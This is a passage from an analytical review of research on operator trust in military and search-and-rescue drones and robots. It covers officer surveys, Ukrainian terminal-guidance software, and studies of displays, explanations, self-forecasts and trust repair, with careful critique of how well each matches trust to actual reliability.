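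One question was whether advanced AI could run a precisely defined, limited operation by itself, including giving orders to soldiers. Many officers insisted in their comments that a human must remain responsible for lethal force. Some would let AI give orders to other machines but not to people. Others thought AI could give an order when there was practically no alternative, since a human commander would have to give the same one.

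The officers objected to restricting AI to routine data collection, and opposition to such limits grew in the autumn of 2025. Many argued that limits would give an advantage to an enemy who didn't observe them. When answering, the officers had to assume that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved similar uses. This probably made them more accepting, because it removed two common reasons to refuse.

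Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' position as support for a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. But several officers wanted a human to have "the last word", which sounds more like approving each decision in advance. A drone that attacks unless someone stops it would have a human on the loop, but nobody would have to approve the attack first. The survey covered AI in warfare generally, so it doesn't show which arrangement the officers would want for a drone.

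Lushenko also cites a 2025 study by Marina Miron and colleagues, who examined senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. He says the officers' attitudes to AI, whether it supported battlefield or strategic decisions, depended on much the same considerations as those of the American officers. The study's title, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, suggests that its main subject is technology that enhances soldiers' own abilities, so it is at best indirect evidence about drones.

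### What drone operators in Lithuania care about

Most military surveys cover future or senior officers, who may never fly a drone. Navickienė (2026), in *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, instead interviewed six people who operate drones for the Lithuanian military. She asked what determined their trust, what changed it, and whether age and personality mattered, but not how much autonomy they would accept.

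Even so, their answers help explain which automatic functions an operator might welcome. They mentioned weather, the control range, and the stability of the radio link and video signal. They also wanted to know that the drone had a built-in lost-link procedure and would return safely. An operator can't do anything once the link is lost, so letting the drone fly itself takes no control away and may save the aircraft.

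Some operators lost trust when equipment did not perform as the manufacturer had claimed. They thought regular training and long experience with the same system helped, and they valued commanders who tolerated mistakes. Navickienė's finding that positive trust predominated is encouraging, but six interviews can't show how common such trust is in the Lithuanian forces or whether it is justified.

These operators judged drones largely by what happened in particular conditions, whereas the cadets and war college officers judged short descriptions. An operator might let a drone fly itself after losing the link but refuse to let it attack on its own.

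### The autonomy already in use in Ukraine

In Ukraine, losing the radio link is one of the main reasons to give an armed drone more autonomy. Jamming is often worst near the target, and many drones use software for the last 500 metres that lets the pilot complete an attack without a working link.

This stays within most of the limits that officers set in the surveys, because a person still selects the target. On the Australian scale, it resembles the human-controlled robot that performs some preset functions alone, which 87% of the cadets would have deployed with. The difference is that the pilot can't call off the attack once the link fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, and if a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time, the pilot may not see it.

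None of the surveys described this arrangement, in which a person chooses the target but can no longer intervene afterwards. A human in the loop is usually the stricter demand, but an officer who makes it could accept this arrangement because a human decided to attack. An officer who wants only a human on the loop could reject it because nobody can stop the drone after that decision.

The software is also cheap. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, estimates that adding AI targeting to a drone costs about 1,000 hryvnia, or $25 (War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, 2025). Suppose, for illustration, that a drone costs $500 and hits its target 40% of the time. The software would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate to 42%. With such a low threshold, an army has good reason to fit the software whether or not its soldiers trust it.

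Soldiers' experience with targeting software has been mixed. Viktor Sakharchuk, the head of the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, said in April 2025 that do-it-yourself drone kits with poorly trained software had flooded the front the year before and quickly failed. He argued that targeting software works only if developers train and test it with soldiers in combat. Sakharchuk has a commercial reason to criticise amateur kits, but his account fits what the Lithuanian operators said about equipment that doesn't do what its maker promised. A soldier who had watched several of those kits miss would be right to distrust the next one until it had proved reliable, even if its software was much better.

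The spread of the software doesn't show how much autonomy Ukrainian soldiers find acceptable. They may use it because jamming leaves them no other way to hit a target, just as the American controllers may have called in Reapers for the missile the aircraft carried. Some may dislike giving up control for the last 500 metres but dislike losing the drone even more. Others may no longer think of it as autonomy, much as few people think of anti-lock brakes as overriding the driver.

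## What brings trust closer to what the drone can do?

Accurate forecasts of how well a machine will do a particular task have the best evidence for matching trust to ability. People who saw such forecasts left easy tasks to the machine and did more of the difficult ones themselves. Operators can also learn that they have underrated a machine by watching it work alone. The evidence for more detailed displays and explanations is weaker, because they often make people trust or agree with a machine more without making them better at noticing its mistakes. Most of this evidence comes from ground robots and computer simulations, so it applies only indirectly to drones in flight.

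Raising an operator's trust can make it match the drone's reliability less well. Suppose two operators both expect their drones to be right 70% of the time, and a reassuring briefing raises both estimates to 90%. The briefing corrects the first operator, whose drone is right 90% of the time, but doubles the overtrust of the second, whose drone is right only 50% of the time, from 20 to 40 percentage points. To find out whether a remedy improves calibration, researchers need to test it with a machine that is sometimes reliable and sometimes not, and check that people treat the machine differently in the two cases.

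### Watching robots work alone

An operator who takes over whenever a robot hesitates never finds out whether it would have managed by itself, so undertrust can last a long time. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), two expert operators watched their robots search without help. Both belonged to the Australian team that had built the system for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors. The team tied for the top score in the 2021 final and came second on a tie-break.

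Four of the study's 16 missions were earlier cave runs that the researchers analysed from logs. The other 12 were half-hour searches at a test site in Brisbane, on three courses with 16 hidden objects each. On each course, an operator first directed a team of three or four ground robots, then watched them search it by themselves. The software raised so many false alarms that the operator checked its detections in both kinds of run.

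| Objects found (of 16) | Operator 1 directing | Operator 1 watching | Operator 2 directing | Operator 2 watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

In total, the robots found 90 objects with an operator directing them and 79 without. The paper gives 81 for the autonomous runs, apparently because it includes two objects that the operator confirmed just after time ran out. Most of the gap comes from one run on the second course, in which the robots had trouble with a narrow passage. In the other five pairs of runs, they found 76 objects with an operator directing them and 72 without.

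In interviews afterwards, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. One had predicted that the robots' route would leave them too little time to cover the course, and admitted that this was wrong. Another comment was that the operator should watch robots in narrow gaps, take over there if necessary, and otherwise leave them alone. That is a good sign for calibration, because it separates the conditions in which the robots needed help from those in which they didn't.

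One operator also recalled an earlier cave run in which the team took over because they lacked confidence in the software, and in doing so rolled robots over and damaged them. Trust didn't depend only on how well the robots worked. Before one run, an operator was in a bad mood after some robot trouble, and said this might have been why he wanted to intervene more often.

Robinson and colleagues didn't ask the operators before each autonomous run to predict how many objects the robots would find, though this would have been easy. As a result, nobody can calculate whether the operators' estimates became more accurate. The operators had also done about 100 runs each and knew why a robot might stop at a gap, whereas a fire crew who saw it stop might learn only that it sometimes does. And since the operators belonged to the team behind the software, they had an obvious reason to be pleased when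 it did well.

One operator suggested that new operators start by watching autonomous runs. This could help if the runs show the robots' usual range of performance. The robots found 82% of the objects on average, but all of them in the best run and 44% in the worst. A trainee who saw only the worst run would trust the robots too little, and a course that used only successful demonstrations would teach trainees to trust them too much, even if each demonstration was realistic.

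### How much should the display show?

An operator who can see why a drone has chosen a route can judge whether the reason is good. A planner might notice, for example, that the software has sent the drone up a valley on the assumption that the missing walker is fit, when his family has just said he has a bad knee. But a screen that shows everything takes longer to read. *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (Wang, 2023) reports two experiments at Virginia Tech that tested how much detail to show.

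In one experiment, 25 students assigned four search teams to parts of a map, in up to five rounds, until they found a missing person. A computer model simulated where the person might have gone. Each student used four displays of the model's results and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model and how well they understood it.

| Display, from least to most detail | Median trust | Median understanding |
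|---|---|---|
| Rings around the starting point | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Search areas shaded by probability | 5 | 5.5 |
| Heat map | 5.17 | 5.8 |
| Simulated paths of the missing person | 5.33 | 5 |

Trust was two points higher with the simulated paths than with the rings, although the underlying model was the same. Students felt they understood the heat map best, so beyond a certain point more detail seems to have made the model harder to follow.

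The students also followed the model much more closely with the heat map than with the rings. Wang measured this by dividing the probability of the area a student chose by the highest probability still available, so a student who always picked the most likely area would score 1. The median was 0.72 with the heat map and 0.27 with the rings. The rings don't show which areas the model considers most likely, so students using them could hardly follow its advice, and the gap may not reflect how willing they were to rely on it. Their lower trust with the rings may also have been reasonable, since the rings were less useful for the task.

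It is less clear whether more detail led to better searches. *Level of detail in visualization for human autonomy teaming*, which appears to report the same experiment, concludes that the most detailed display made decisions more accurate but slower. The slowdown is fairly clear, since students spent at least a third longer on each round with the simulated paths than with any other display. Students also tended to find the person in fewer rounds with the paths than with the rings, but this difference was not significant after Wang corrected for multiple comparisons, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

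In the other experiment, 38 participants who were new to search and rescue supervised a simulated drone that recommended its own flying height and labelled what it saw as a clue, a distraction or the missing person. Participants could accept a label, send the drone lower for a better picture, or send people to check. The most detailed display used coloured marks to show how the terrain and the missing person's likely location had raised or lowered the flight path.

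Participants trusted the system more with the most detailed display (5.45 out of 7) than with the least detailed one (4.76). But they followed its height recommendations (83% and 79% of the time) and its labels (50% and 46%) about equally often with both. Their scores and workload didn't differ significantly either. The drone's detector was equally good with every display, so the more detailed display raised trust without making the drone any better.

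Wang also tested a display that changed with the participant's trust. After each step, participants rated how much they trusted the drone's recommendations. The display stayed the same if the rating had gone up, but if it had levelled off, the software usually showed more detail to raise it. This design would be risky on a real drone because the software ignored whether the drone had been right. If the detector were poor and operators sensibly stopped trusting it, the display would keep changing until they trusted the detector again.

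A better design would compare the operator's reliance with the drone's reliability and prompt the operator when the two didn't match. Wang reports that Okamura and Yamada found such prompts improved calibration, particularly when people trusted a system too much. In their simulation, however, the software could use the drone's true reliability in each kind of weather. A real drone would have to estimate its reliability, and a prompt based on a wrong estimate could make calibration worse.

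Wang's only evidence from professionals is an informal interview, which can't show how either display would affect a rescue team's calibration. The rescue professional wanted predictions of where the missing person would be later, which students in a pilot study had found confusing. The professional also relied mainly on the map to make decisions, so Wang concludes that designers should avoid covering it with information about the software. Students who don't know how to read terrain might never notice that this information was in the way.

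### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation should help an operator see when a machine has gone wrong. Nguyen and colleagues compared ways to explain cyberattack alerts on drones, including a dashboard and a chatbot. Their study is a useful test because six of the software's 20 verdicts were wrong. The dashboard and the chatbot drew on the same evidence, and both could show which measurements had influenced a verdict most, what would have to change to produce a different verdict, and what would happen if the user altered a value. Any difference between them should therefore come mostly from how they presented that evidence.

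People with only the software's verdict agreed with it 74% of the time, compared with 86% for those with the dashboard and 89% for those with the chatbot. If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, these figures and the accuracy of their decisions imply the following averages:

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted (of 14) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
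| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 6) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

On this calculation, explanations helped with undertrust, since people who got them rejected about one correct verdict instead of three or four. Every group still accepted most of the wrong verdicts, so explanations didn't help with overtrust. The table understates the harm because it leaves out how much more often people with explanations, especially those with the chatbot, gave up their own correct answers.

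The group that saw only the software's verdicts agreed with them at the rate closest to its 70% reliability, but made the worst decisions. They accepted 76% of the correct verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell them apart. An operator who follows a 70% reliable system 70% of the time isn't well calibrated if they choose when to follow it almost at random.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made people less inclined to check the evidence. The kind of explanation may also matter, because all of these tools show how the software reached its verdict, which is different from whether the verdict is right. Suppose a person detector flags a rock and lists the object as warm, rounded and about the size of a person. All of that may be true of the rock. To catch the mistake, the operator needs evidence against the verdict, such as an earlier photograph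 with the rock in the same place.

The researchers propose, but didn't test, making people check the chatbot's claim before they can agree with it, for instance by matching it to a particular pattern in the data. This would suit a team reviewing pictures after a flight better than a soldier with ten seconds to approve a target. The study required participants to have experience with AI but not with flying drones, so a drone pilot who knew what normal data from the aircraft looked like might catch more of the errors.

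### When the machine forecasts its own success

A system can estimate its chance of success before a task, rather than only explain the result afterwards, so the operator can plan. If a rescue drone reported before take-off that it would detect only 40% of people under dense trees, the team leader would know to send searchers there even if the drone found nobody.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested such forecasts with 155 people recruited online. Each person had to get a simulated ground robot across a grid and could switch at any time between driving it by hand and letting it drive itself. Debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself, and falling into a crater ended the task. Participants started each task with five bonus points and lost all five if the robot fell into a crater,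 or three if they gave up. Driving by hand was safe, but each move lost them a tenth of a point.

To make a forecast, the software simulated each course 100 times. A simulated robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost one point per move and 100 for falling into a crater. The software compared the scores above zero with those below zero to choose one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw these forecasts, while others saw labels picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks with no forecast.

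The researchers measured reliance by subtracting the person's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. If the robot made 30 moves and the person made 10, reliance was (30 − 10) / 40, or 0.5. A score of 1 meant the robot did all the driving, and −1 meant the person did. With calculated forecasts, participants left more of the driving to the robot when the label was "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad". Well-calibrated operators should show this pattern, but none of the display studies found it.

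Significantly fewer tasks ended in a crater when people had calculated forecasts than when they had none. But more tasks ended with the person giving up, so part of the improvement came from not finishing. Giving up can be the right decision if the alternative is losing the robot. Conlon and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 and call it moderate, but their published test result and number of tasks give about 0.15, which researchers would usually call small.

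The forecasts didn't significantly raise ratings of trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). This doesn't count against them, because an accurate forecast should raise trust on easy courses and lower it on hard ones, which may leave the average unchanged. Judged by the questionnaires alone, the forecasts would seem to have done very little.

Participants tended to follow the forecasts whether or not they were accurate. When a course full of craters was randomly labeled "very good", people were still inclined to let the robot drive. They had little other information, much like the West Point cadets who gave more weight to advice from a source described as well tested. Even some of the calculated forecasts may have been too optimistic, because the simulations, as the paper describes them, assumed that the robot always followed its proper driving rules. Some participants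 had a robot that moved at random about half the time.

A forecast therefore needs its own test before anyone relies on it. If a drone forecasts an 80% chance of success for each of 50 missions, about 40 of them should succeed. If only 25 do, an operator who believes the forecasts will overtrust the drone by 30 percentage points. Percentages are easier to check this way than labels, because a label such as "good" doesn't correspond to a specific success rate.

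Conlon and colleagues warn that a forecast made before a long or complicated task may no longer apply by the end, and that operators may then push the machine beyond what it can do. For example, a drone that took off in clear air might fly into smoke ten minutes later while the screen still shows "very good". The researchers plan to work on forecasts that change during the task.

### Repairing trust, or having enough of it

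Much of the research on trust after a failure is about how to restore it. A robot can apologise, deny fault, explain what happened or promise to do better. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, describe the results as mixed. Apologies tend to work better soon after the failure, explanations work less well when the failure was serious, and no method has proved better than the others.

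Webb and Hunt argue that a team needs only enough trust for its current task and situation, so restoring trust is too narrow an aim. A slow robot mapping an empty building requires much less trust than an unreliable drone near civilians. When trust doesn't match the task, they propose three kinds of response: build trust up, reduce it with a warning about the machine's limits, or lower the trust the task requires by giving people more control. They want teams to agree before a mission on when control should pass from machine to human.

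Suppose a team leader will rule out a slope on the drone's word only if it detects at least 80% of people there. The right response depends on what the drone can do as well as on what the leader believes:

| Leader's estimate | True detection rate | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | Show the leader the drone's test results, so that trust rises |
| 90% | 60% | Warn the leader about the trees, and search the slope on foot |
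| 60% | 60% | Leave the leader's trust alone, and search the slope on foot |

In the last case, the leader is right not to trust the drone with the task. If the leader's estimate had been 90% until the drone missed someone, an apology that restored it would undo a useful correction. Repairing trust makes sense when the cause of the failure is gone, such as a cracked lens that the team has replaced. Even then, a test flight would be better evidence than an apology.

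In an earlier experiment, Webb, Hunt and their colleagues tracked 22 people who each worked with two ground robots in a space of about 200 square metres. In one condition, the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. One participant said that in a real gas leak, "I'd be dead", and added, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most.

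Webb and Hunt suggest that movement could give early warning of falling trust without interrupting the mission for a questionnaire. But a correlation among 22 people can't show whether moving together builds trust or results from it. The measure would also be hard to apply to a drone pilot, who may be in a vehicle a kilometre from the aircraft.

Participants were especially frustrated when a robot stood nearby and didn't respond. Webb and Hunt think lights or sounds that show a robot's state could reduce the damage to trust. Drone operators might benefit too, since some pilots already listen to the engine when they doubt their instruments. But such a signal would help operators calibrate their trust only if it changed when the drone's performance did. A green light that showed only that the drone was switched on could easily reassure a crew whose drone had lost its position.

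Webb and Hunt's proposal has a weakness similar to that of Wang's adaptive display. Their robots would estimate people's trust from their behaviour, and might try to repair it when people delegate less, watch more closely or take over more often. But a good operator does the same when a drone starts to fail. The framework also includes warnings to reduce trust, but to choose between a warning and a repair, the software would need accurate information about the drone's reliability at that moment, which it could simply give to the operator.

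Giving people more control isn't always safe either. The competition team damaged robots by taking over, and a Watchkeeper pilot cut the engine of a drone that was recovering by itself. More control also requires more people, which a rescue team may not have. Anyone planning to reduce autonomy when trust is low therefore has to consider whether the operator would do better than the drone.

Poor calibration can also go unnoticed when the drone is reliable enough for the current task. Suppose a crew thinks its drone detects 95% of people, but it really detects 70%. If the crew uses it only to decide which slope to search first, a detection rate of 60% would be enough, so the mistake causes no problems. It would start to matter if the crew used the same drone to decide which slope to skip.
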